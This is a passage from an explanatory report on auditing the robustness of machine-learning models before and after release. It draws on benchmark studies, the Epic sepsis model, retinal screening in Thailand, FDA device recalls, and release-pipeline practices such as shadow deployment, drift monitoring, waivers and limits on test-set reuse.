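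An average over corruptions would predict accuracy on the road only if each corruption were weighted by how often it occurs there. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness in terms of how often each corruption occurs in practice, but their benchmark counts all 15 equally. Fog therefore makes up one-fifteenth of the score whether the car is in London or Cairo. Even a correctly weighted average would not be enough, because a rare condition can still cause a fatal accident. As with scanner types, the developer should set a separate limit for each condition that matters. If the model can't meet the limit in fog, the developer can exclude fog from the claim, provided the car can detect fog and stop relying on the model.

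### Who should choose the conditions and thresholds

A 10-point limit is hard to justify. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the tolerance should depend on the use, allowing less deterioration where the risks are greater, as in clinical decisions. The EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold, so for now providers largely choose their own. The researchers worry that this leads to arbitrary choices, and propose that standards bodies list the likely changes for each field and give guidance on thresholds.

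D'Amour and colleagues would put less weight on standard tests. They found that models which did well on one stress test often did no better on another, so a fixed set of tests can easily miss the weakness that matters for a particular use. They recommend developing good practice for designing tests specific to each application. The two proposals are compatible if a shared list serves as a minimum to which each application adds its own tests.

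No single party knows enough to choose the test conditions and the threshold alone. The car's operator has weather records and knows which mistakes would be dangerous. The developer knows where the model is likely to be weak, but also benefits from an easy criterion. It seems best for the operator to set the threshold, with advice from safety specialists, and for both sides to propose conditions. The auditor can look for obvious omissions and ask for the reasoning behind each limit. For the X-ray model, radiologists should help decide how many missed cases are tolerable, since they know what happens to a patient whose image waits in the ordinary queue.

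### Whether the scores predict performance in use

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found considerable support for the idea that developers could avoid much of this work just by improving ordinary accuracy. For more than 3,000 models, they plotted accuracy on ordinary test data against accuracy on shifted data, after rescaling both figures with Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function used in randomized smoothing. In many cases the points fell close to a straight line, whatever the model's design, size or length of training. The line explained over 98% of the variation for the satellite images and over 99% for several sets of small photographs.

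They also showed how such a line can arise. In a simplified setting with two classes and random noise, a shift can bring the classes closer together or increase the noise. If it brings them 30% closer, the line has a slope of about 0.7:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ 0.7 × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

A model with 95% ordinary accuracy would then score about 87.5% on the shifted data, and one with 90% would score about 81.5%. The better model stays ahead, but both lose accuracy. A developer can't know the slope without testing several models on labelled data from the new setting.

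This result is consistent with the one for the 50 copies of ResNet-50 because the two studies compared different ranges of models. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, so ordinary accuracy explained most of the differences. The 50 copies had almost the same ordinary accuracy, so it could not explain the differences among them. An auditor judging one finished model is closer to the second situation.

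The pattern has exceptions, which matter especially in medicine. On the WILDS tumour images, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding random noise to small photographs also broke the pattern, with the line explaining only 44% of the variation. Giving the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs raised that figure to 93%. On wildlife-camera images, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on the wildlife images.

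*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the relationship can even reverse. Noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the models with better held-out accuracy do worse on shifted data. A developer who chose between such models by their held-out accuracy would tend to pick a worse one for the new setting.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to check models on new data without labels. The tester runs pairs of neural networks on familiar and new data and counts how often each pair gives the same answer. Across eight datasets, when accuracy on new data was linearly related to accuracy on familiar data, agreement was too, with nearly the same slope. When the link for accuracy was weak, so was the link for agreement. A hospital could try this on unlabelled images from a new scanner before paying radiologists to label them.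 A weak link in agreement would be a good reason to distrust the models' scores on familiar data. A strong link would not guarantee that those scores are reliable, because the pattern was observed on those eight datasets and may not hold elsewhere.

All these studies compare scores on one test set with scores on another, and none tracks a system in daily use. There, staff may ignore its output or submit unsuitable images, as the deployment records discussed later show. The scores are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting error rates in practice.

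### Old and leaked benchmarks

A public benchmark becomes less informative as developers use it. Its questions can leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination, and a model may then reproduce an answer it has memorised. Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked and the model gets them all right. If it answers 70% of the others correctly, its score is 76%. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to state whether they trained on the ImageNet-C corruptions, but someone buying a model trained on images from across the internet may be unable to find out.

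Testers can check for contamination by writing new questions of similar difficulty. A much lower score on the new questions suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, because those questions may be harder. Models also scored lower on a new CIFAR-10 test set that researchers built by closely following the original procedure. Miller and colleagues found that the old scores still predicted the new ones almost perfectly, so an old benchmark can rank models correctly while overstating how well each will do on new data.

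Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Even a new benchmark may not measure what a buyer cares about. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, cite a warning from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that many evaluators do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. An auditor should record a benchmark's version and age, and what is known about the model's exposure to it. For the X-ray model, the safest test images are those the hospital took after the developer finished training and has never shared.

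## What the record of deployed systems shows

A pre-release test uses data chosen and labelled in advance. Once a system is in use, researchers can compare its scores with what happens to the patients who actually arrive and watch what staff do with its output. Medicine has the best evidence of this kind because hospitals keep detailed records and regulators publish recalls.

### The Epic sepsis model

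In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that regularly recalculates each patient's sepsis risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated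 with antibiotics in time.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the choice of threshold. A different threshold would have changed the number of missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learnt to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

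A later study of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), measured how much this mattered. Using scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than guessing, using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors order when they suspect a serious infection.

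An audit could have found this before release. The claim to be tested should have been that the model identifies sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The data provenance entry would have recorded how Epic defined a case and when each input enters the patient's record. Antibiotic orders were among the inputs, so an auditor would have had good reason to rerun the model on old records, using only data entered before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

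Separate results for each hospital would have exposed another weakness. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a study of nine hospitals summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

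Before release, an auditor could also have estimated the number of false alarms from old records, but could not have known how nurses would respond after weeks of alerts that were mostly wrong.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a different kind of model, defines sepsis clinically instead of by billing codes, and is trained on data from each hospital that installs it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems, with the threshold set in each system so that the model caught 60% of cases.

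| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUC in the same four systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better in each. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This suggests that Epic had largely fixed the original fault. Still, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that version 2 also uses medication records, so an auditor should check the inputs again.

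The thresholds show why each hospital needs its own test. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Michigan also had to leave 30% of its cases out of the study, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage, so the claim should list these patients as an exclusion.

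The result also depends on what the tester counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, gives version 2 an AUC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. A per-patient evaluation typically uses each patient's highest score, but a nurse sees one score at a time, so the lower figure is closer to what the nurse sees. In the four-system study, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

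Replacing a faulty model can take years. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2 of one model, while more than 100 still used the original.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists, so results could take ten weeks. Google had a model that could read a photograph of the eye in minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

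Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. They visited regularly for eight months, according to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020). The model rejected photographs below a certain quality, and some clinics had poor lighting. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the *MIT Technology Review* article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images it rejected had to visit a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

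The earlier accuracy figures could not show how often the software would reject images. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the algorithm on 25,326 Thai images, all gradable, meaning clear enough to read. Suppose 100 patients have serious disease, and the software rejects the images of 20 and detects disease in 91% of the other 80, missing seven. If half of the 20 never see a specialist, the programme misses 17 patients in all, although the model's measured sensitivity is still 91%.

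An auditor could have found this by testing the whole system, including the quality filter, on unselected photographs from the clinics. The data coverage entry would have shown that the test set contained no poor images, and the list of outside dependencies should have included the internet connection. People's reactions would have been much harder to predict. Nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs, for example, and some patients could not easily take another day off work.

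Google's team changed the study's procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images before anyone referred the patient. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), which Google helped fund, later reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who read every image as a safeguard. The model could therefore perform well in ordinary clinics. Beede's team had found problems mainly in the image filter, the equipment and the referral rules.

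### Recalls of medical devices

Measuring how often AI devices fail requires studies that cover many products. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against its recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. Some had several recalls, bringing the total to 182, of which 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors.

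Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. That share could exaggerate how early recalls happen, since many of the devices had not been on sale long enough for a late recall. But first recalls were still concentrated early when the researchers allowed for the devices' different ages. They estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a first recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that.

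Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, so some companies may have run tests they did not report. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 had a recall. The raw recall rates were 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjustment for other features, devices with missing information about such a study had an estimated 1.39 times the rate of recall, but the 95% interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference. Whether a product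 included hardware mattered more, as 12.1% of combined software and hardware products had a recall, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone.

Together, the two studies give some reason to worry about untested devices, but they don't establish that testing prevents recalls, because companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

Ren and colleagues also linked recalls to problems of use, such as staff not using the software as the manufacturer expected. Of 31 devices with such reports, 12 were recalled. An auditor who recorded the intended users and conditions could have caught some of these problems, especially after watching staff use a prototype, but could not have anticipated every way in which busy staff might use the finished product. Nobody can calculate from these studies how many recalls a robustness audit would have prevented, because a category such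 as "diagnostic error" can include failures caused by a new scanner, a programming mistake or something else.

### Shadow deployment and staged release

A developer can collect some field evidence before anyone relies on the model. In shadow deployment, the model processes live data but nobody acts on its output. For the X-ray model, the hospital would send the model a copy of each new image and store its output where radiologists can't see it. The team would later compare the stored outputs with the radiologists' reports. It could also count rejected images, crashes and delays. A shadow run in the Thai clinics would probably have revealed the problem with the image filter within days.

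A shadow run also keeps the model from influencing the results used to judge it. In the 2026 sepsis study, an alert might have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could help create the case that made it look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after version 2 went live, which suggests the effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The old version ran silently after the new one took over, so the two could be compared on the same patients.

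Shadow runs can take a long time. As calculated earlier, a model with an observed sensitivity of 0.93 needs about 270 true cases to support a claim of 0.90. If one X-ray in 20 shows the disease, that means 5,400 X-rays. A hospital that takes 200 a day would have them in 27 days, but a new scanner that takes 20 a day would need 270 days. Because staff don't see the output, the hospital also can't learn whether they would trust it, ignore it or find it distracting.

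Staged release fills part of that gap. The hospital first uses the model for a small share of patients or at a few sites, and expands only if the results stay within limits it set beforehand. It also needs a quick way to switch back to the old version or to manual work.

Small stages are good at exposing common faults. If the software rejects a fifth of all images, there is a 99% chance that it will reject at least one of the first 20. A modest fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect. Among 20 true cases, a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 misses two on average, and one with a sensitivity of 0.80 misses four. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Early stages should therefore keep a safeguard, such as the specialists who read every image in Thailand.

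If several hospitals are waiting for the model, the developer can draw lots to decide which gets it first. The others then serve as a comparison group, which is useful because patients' outcomes may change for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Monitoring for drift

After full release, the team can watch for drift by comparing current inputs with those from an earlier period. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The team sorts an input into bins and calculates

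PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the share of cases in bin *i* in the earlier data, *a*ᵢ is the share now and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares are identical. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change.

Suppose half of the X-rays used to come from fixed machines and half from mobile ones, and the split is now 70/30. The fixed machines contribute 0.2 × ln(1.4), or 0.067, and the mobile ones contribute −0.2 × ln(0.6), or 0.102. Their sum, the PSI, is about 0.17, a moderate change.

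A PSI of 0.17 shows that the inputs have changed, but not that the model has become less accurate. Suppose the model's sensitivity is 0.95 on fixed machines and 0.85 on mobile ones, and true cases are split between the machines in the same proportions as all X-rays. The move to 70/30 then raises overall sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.92. A move to 30/70 would lower it to 0.88, with the same PSI.

The index can also be zero while accuracy falls. A software update might alter every image from the mobile machines without changing how many images they produce. The hospital might redefine which findings are urgent. Or older patients might start going to a different machine, even though the overall mix of ages and machines stays the same. The team can detect some of these changes by also monitoring pixel values, combinations of inputs and the share of images that the model flags.

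Small samples cause false alarms. With ten equal bins and only 100 new images, the PSI averages about 0.09 against a large reference set even if nothing has changed. With 10,000 images it averages about 0.001. The usual cut-offs are therefore unreliable for a small clinic.

### Late and missing outcomes

To find out whether accuracy has fallen, the team needs the right answers, which often arrive late. A bank that uses a model to approve loans may wait a year or more to see who defaults, and by then it may have approved thousands more loans with the same model. It never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

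Medical outcomes can be missing in a similar way. In the 2026 sepsis study, a case counted only if the patient eventually received a culture and antibiotics, so untreated patients did not count as missed cases. For the X-ray model, radiologists still read every image, so they can find the model's errors. If the hospital stopped reading unflagged images to save money, it would lose its main source of information about missed disease.

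Even a short delay in confirming cases weakens a quarterly check. Suppose the hospital has 100 true cases a quarter and investigates if measured sensitivity is below 0.90. If sensitivity falls from 0.93 to 0.85, the hospital has about a 90% chance of noticing in the first quarter. If it can confirm only 20 of the cases in time for the check, that chance drops to about 60%, and the chance of a false alarm in a quarter when sensitivity is still 0.93 rises from 9% to 16%.

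The team can partly make up for this by having experts label a random sample of images soon after use. The sample must include images the model did not flag, since flagged images contain no missed cases.

### The limits of observation

Researchers can count only the failures that reach a database, and many probably don't. Ren and colleagues searched US adverse-event reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no matching report for 826 of the 903 devices, but 22 of those 826 had been recalled, about half of all recalled devices. Some reports may have used a different product name. Doctors may also not notice that software contributed to an error, and a company can fix a fault in an ordinary update without calling it a recall. A device with no reports may therefore be safe, rarely used or poorly monitored.

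Many health tools also fall outside the FDA's oversight. The effects of AI tools often go unmeasured because evaluation is difficult or not required, according to an October 2025 report in the medical journal *JAMA* that Tobey and colleagues quote.

Observers need a comparison group to tell what would have happened without the model. The 2026 sepsis study measured how well version 2 ranks patients but was not designed to show whether fewer of them died. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, an August 2026 article, reports that the great majority of cleared devices have no linked prospective study of outcomes that matter to patients.

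Finally, the system may change during the study. The Thai team changed its referral procedure partway through, which was right for the patients but means that results from before and after describe different systems. Clinicians also adapt to a model's alerts, and suppliers update the software. The hospital should therefore store the model version, threshold and procedure in use with every output, so that a later auditor can tell which system produced it.

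## How audits become a routine part of the release process

Every new version of a model needs its own tests, a release decision and a record of both. A team that releases often will probably skip some of this work unless its release process requires it.

### What teams do

Six years ago, many organisations had barely considered attacks on their models. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare and banking. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were prepared to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that software libraries such as TensorFlow protected models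 from attack.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. About 17% said somebody had got round one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of these cases were errors by self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In another, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and sabotaged the labels. An organisation's size did not help to predict how many protective measures it had, but its past incidents did, so some organisations may have added protection only after something went wrong.

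Engineers who run models every day describe more established routines. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 of them, recruited in 2021 and 2022. Ten described releasing new models in stages. Software retrained the models on a schedule, but engineers still read the results and decided when a model could move to the next stage. Ten also reported updating their test data after failures in use. Updating the data keeps the tests relevant but makes scores hard to compare from year to year, so a team also needs a fixed test set.

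More recent interviews help explain why teams add automatic checks late. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) spoke to 13 practitioners in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025. Developers usually build a first model in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, and look at each result before continuing. Once the code runs automatically, nobody looks at each result, so the team has to write checks to replace that inspection. The researchers call this postponed work "oversight debt". One participant's checks stop the pipeline when the data are poor, and two participants test models on data that shift from week to week.

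None of these studies measures how many companies audit robustness. Their samples are small and were recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so ordinary practice may be less developed than the interviews suggest. The field also lacks common standards. A practitioner quoted in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) said that best practices for automatic testing are "less defined" than for other software. In a survey for *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), more than half of the 22 respondents had done no more than read about quality attributes, the properties by which engineers judge software.

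### From candidate to release

Suppose the developer of the X-ray model has started work on version 2.4. The steps below are based on practices that engineers report, but the details are invented.

Before training, software checks that every image has a label, a recorded scanner type and pixel values in the expected range. It also checks that no patient appears in both the training and test images. If a check fails, the pipeline stops. This is safer than issuing a warning because people get used to warnings. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that he or she typically ignored most alerts.

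Every candidate model then goes through a set of tests that takes a few minutes. The tests measure sensitivity and false alarms for each scanner type, apply a few corruptions that caused trouble before, and check that saving an image in another lossless format doesn't change the output.

In *The ML Test Score*, Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017) recommend comparing each candidate with both a fixed limit and the previous version. If the team required only that sensitivity fall by no more than one percentage point from the previous version, five versions in a row could each lose a point and pass, leaving the hospital with a model five points worse. A fixed minimum of 0.90 limits that decline, but on its own it would allow a sudden fall from 0.97 to 0.91.

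Most candidates go no further. If the team wants to release one, it runs the full battery, which adds all the corruptions, any attacks the claim covers and a test on images the developers have never seen. It must run the full battery after any change to the model's weights, threshold or image processing, and after any retraining, even if only the random seed changes.

Computing time is seldom the main obstacle. Testing 10,000 images with 15 corruptions at five severities requires 750,000 predictions, which takes 12.5 minutes at 1,000 a second. Attacks take longer. PGD with 100 steps and ten starting points requires 10 million gradient calculations for the same images. If each calculation takes as long as three predictions, the attack runs for more than eight hours, so the team might run it overnight or on a sample of the images.

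The pipeline saves the results in a record tied to that version by a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The record also lists the code, the data, the hardware, the failed tests and how many times the team has used each test set. One participant in the study by Shome and colleagues tracks which inputs produced which predictions, so that the team can investigate odd results. Another handles client data too sensitive to store. A developer in that position could keep the hash and summary results, and leave the X-rays at the hospital for an auditor to inspect.

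The pipeline can block a release by itself, but it shouldn't approve one by itself for a medical product. An auditor first judges whether the record supports the claim, and the developer's head of clinical safety then decides whether to release the version. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to judge an automatic gate. Over four weeks, a gate for language-model applications approved 36 of 38 runs and marked two for rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version. No approved build triggered a rollback in a later run, but the same gate assessed those later runs, so any faults it can't detect would have been missed again.

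After approval, the hospital runs version 2.4 in shadow and then releases it in stages. It should first check that the model loads on its servers, because a new model may depend on code that older servers lack. Breck and colleagues also advise teams to practise switching back to the previous version when there is no emergency. In *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, Bayram and Ahmed (2024) define resilience as the ability to recover from a failure and distinguish it from robustness. The hospital needs resilience too, because an audit can miss faults.

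### Failures and waivers

If version 2.4 fails a test, version 2.3 stays in use while the team looks for the cause. The team should also run the failed test on version 2.3. If that version has the same fault, patients are already exposed to it, and the hospital may have to stop using the model on the affected scanner. A test that crashes should block the release too, or the team could release a bad model because the test software broke.

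Sometimes a team has a good reason to release a version that failed its audit. Suppose version 2.4 fixes a crash on images from scanner A but flags only 186 of 200 true cases from scanner C, where the plan requires 189. The simplest solution is to narrow the claim to scanners A and B and have the hospital send images from C to the ordinary queue. If the hospital wants to use the model on C too, it needs a waiver, which is a written decision to accept, for a limited time, a result below the acceptance criterion.

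Whoever grants the waiver should be responsible for patients' safety and gain nothing from an early release. Here, that could be the hospital's medical director. The auditor shouldn't grant it, because they may later have to judge how well it worked. The waiver should identify the model version, the scanner and the missed criterion, and give an expiry date. It should also require a safeguard, such as having a radiologist read every image from scanner C the same day.

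The pipeline needs to enforce the waiver's expiry date automatically. If nobody has recorded a pass within, say, 60 days, it can stop sending images from scanner C to the model. The waiver should end sooner if the developer changes the model or if radiologists find more missed cases than the waiver allows. A renewal should require new evidence and approval from somebody more senior. If the hospital keeps renewing the same waiver, either the criterion is too strict or nobody is fixing the fault.

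### Changes that call for a new audit

The audit file already contains expiry conditions, but the team also has to decide in advance what to do when one occurs and how to handle smaller changes.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New wording on the results screen | Short battery |
| Retrained model, new threshold or new image processing | Full battery and a new conclusion from the auditor, who can reuse the parts of the file that still apply |
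| New scanner type, new group of patients or new use of the output | New claim and new audit |
| Update to a scanner's software | Test on fresh images from that scanner |
| Drift alarm, or low sensitivity in the quarterly sample | Investigation, then a new audit if the evidence no longer fits the conditions of use |
| Serious error that the tests should have caught | Review of the test plan, then a new audit |
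| Twelve months since the last audit | New audit |

Changes made by other people are easy to miss. A participant in the study by Shome and colleagues described a modified database query that did not stop the pipeline but could have caused damage of "close to millions of euros". Breck and colleagues met teams that relied on a larger team to notice problems in shared data, although the larger team's checks might not have covered what the smaller teams needed. Similarly, some organisations interviewed by Kumar and colleagues expected their cloud provider to supply robust models.

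The X-ray developer uses a base network from an outside supplier. Its contract with the supplier should require notice and a description of any change, and should keep the old version available long enough for a new audit. If the network runs on the supplier's servers, the developer can also send the network the same 500 images every night and compare the outputs with stored ones. If the outputs normally match exactly, any difference means something has changed, and the team should run its tests.

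This comparison is harder with a language model that gives varying answers to the same question. The team can track the share of correct answers instead. If the model usually answers 90% of 400 fixed questions correctly, chance will rarely move the result by more than three percentage points, so a drop to 85% would be worth investigating. A supplier may also withdraw the old version before the team finishes auditing the new one, so the hospital needs a fallback, such as having radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival.

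### Repeated tests on the same data

The more candidates a team tests, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 unacceptable candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team could then release an unacceptable candidate with a test result that looks sound.

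A stricter criterion reduces this risk but also makes good models fail more often. To keep the overall risk at or below 5%, the team can allow each of the 20 tests an error rate of 0.25%. With 200 true cases and a required sensitivity of 0.90, a model must then flag at least 192 of them, instead of 187, to pass under the Wilson method. A model with a true sensitivity of 0.95 would reach 187 about 87% of the time, but 192 only 33% of the time.

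Public rankings have a similar problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. The site allowed a few companies to test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that corresponds to winning nearly two in three head-to-head votes.

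Similar models tend to pass or fail together, so testing candidates on the same images would, by itself, make the chance of at least one pass lower than 64%. But reusing the images also lets developers learn from the results, which makes the test less reliable. If they base the next ten candidates on the one with the best score, part of that score was luck on those particular images, and the new candidates inherit some of the luck because they give similar answers. After many rounds, the model may perform better on the test images than on new patients, even though nobody trained it on those images.

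*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that limits how often a test set is reused. One group holds the test set, and the developers submit models. The group holding the test set sets a condition, such as that each new model must be two percentage points more accurate than the old one. It also chooses an error tolerance ε, an acceptable probability δ of a wrong result, and the number of models *H* to test. The software calculates how many labelled examples it needs and counts each use of the test set. When the limit is reached, it prompts for a new set, and the developers may then use the old one in their work.

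For the accuracy of a single model, the basic formula is

*n* = ln(1/δ) / 2ε²

If the developers never see the results, the system divides the permitted risk δ equally among the *H* models, using δ/*H* for each. If they learn whether each model passed, they can use that result to adjust the next one. The guarantee must then hold for all 2^*H* possible sequences of passes and failures, so the system uses δ/2^*H*. With 32 models, δ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01, it needs about 63,000 examples without feedback and 157,000 with it.

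A third option gives developers feedback but still needs only 63,000 examples. Developers learn of each failure, but as soon as a model passes, the system requires a new test set. While a set is in use, every previous answer has been a failure, so there are only *H* possible histories to allow for instead of 2^*H*.

Comparing a new model with an old one takes even more examples, but most of them don't need labels. An example on which both models give the same answer can't affect the difference in their accuracy, so the system needs labels only where they disagree. When the models disagree on at most 10% of examples, about 2,200 labels per new model are enough to measure the difference to within one percentage point. Renggli and colleagues also tried the system on eight successive models from a contest to recognise emotions in messages. The contest's 5,509 test messages were enough to apply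 two of the three test conditions with a tolerance of two percentage points. The basic formula would have required 44,268.

Even the options that need fewer cases may require too many X-rays to be practical. For 20 candidates, a tolerance of five percentage points and a total risk of 5%, the basic formula requires 1,199 true cases from each scanner type if the team stops using the test set once a candidate passes. With unrestricted feedback, it requires 3,372. It would be more practical to let the developers use one test set as often as they like and keep a second set sealed for the one or two candidates they propose for release.

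The 2019 version of ease.ml/ci can test a model's accuracy but not measures such as AUC, and it doesn't detect drift. A hospital could still use it to test sensitivity, which is accuracy on patients who have the condition.

### The ML Test Score and open tools

A team can use the ML Test Score to find gaps in its pipeline. The score covers 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, or a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with group totals of 6, 6, 5 and 1 scores 1.

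Breck and colleagues used the checklist in interviews with 36 teams at Google. No more than 80% of the teams used any one test. One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that prepared the model's inputs. Another realised it could not tell whether its worldwide service was failing in a single country. Few teams checked whether their software calculated inputs in the same way during training and use, although such differences had caused problems for many of them. In the X-ray model, this fault could occur if the hospital's software converted pixel values differently from the developer's.

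However, the score is a poor measure of robustness. None of the 28 tests uses corrupted or adversarial inputs, and the closest one measures quality on important subgroups. A system could therefore earn the maximum score of 7 without being tested on either kind of input. The bands are also odd, because a team that ran all 28 tests by hand would score 3.5, which falls in the band for "strong levels of automated testing".

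Open-source tools can do much of the mechanical work. Most of the tools in the table come from the interviews by Shankar and colleagues and by Shome and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues mention the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and the other two tools appeared in earlier sections.

| Function | Examples | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of data and model versions | DVC | Which data belong in the test set |
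| Record training runs and results | MLflow | Which results matter for the claim |
| Run the steps in order | Airflow, Kubeflow | Which failures should stop a release |
| Attack a model | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, AutoAttack | What the attacker knows and may change |
| Test the behaviour of language systems | CheckList | Which answers are acceptable |
| Display measurements and send alerts | Grafana | When to send an alert |

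The right-hand column is usually harder to fill in. An engineer at a large cloud company told Shankar and colleagues that the infrastructure for alerts wasn't difficult to build, but that nobody knew what levels should trigger them.

### Risk tiers and cost

A company with several products can sort them into tiers, so that it spends less on auditing a photo booth than on auditing medical software.

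| Tier | Example | Work before release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles | Short battery | The product's lead engineer |
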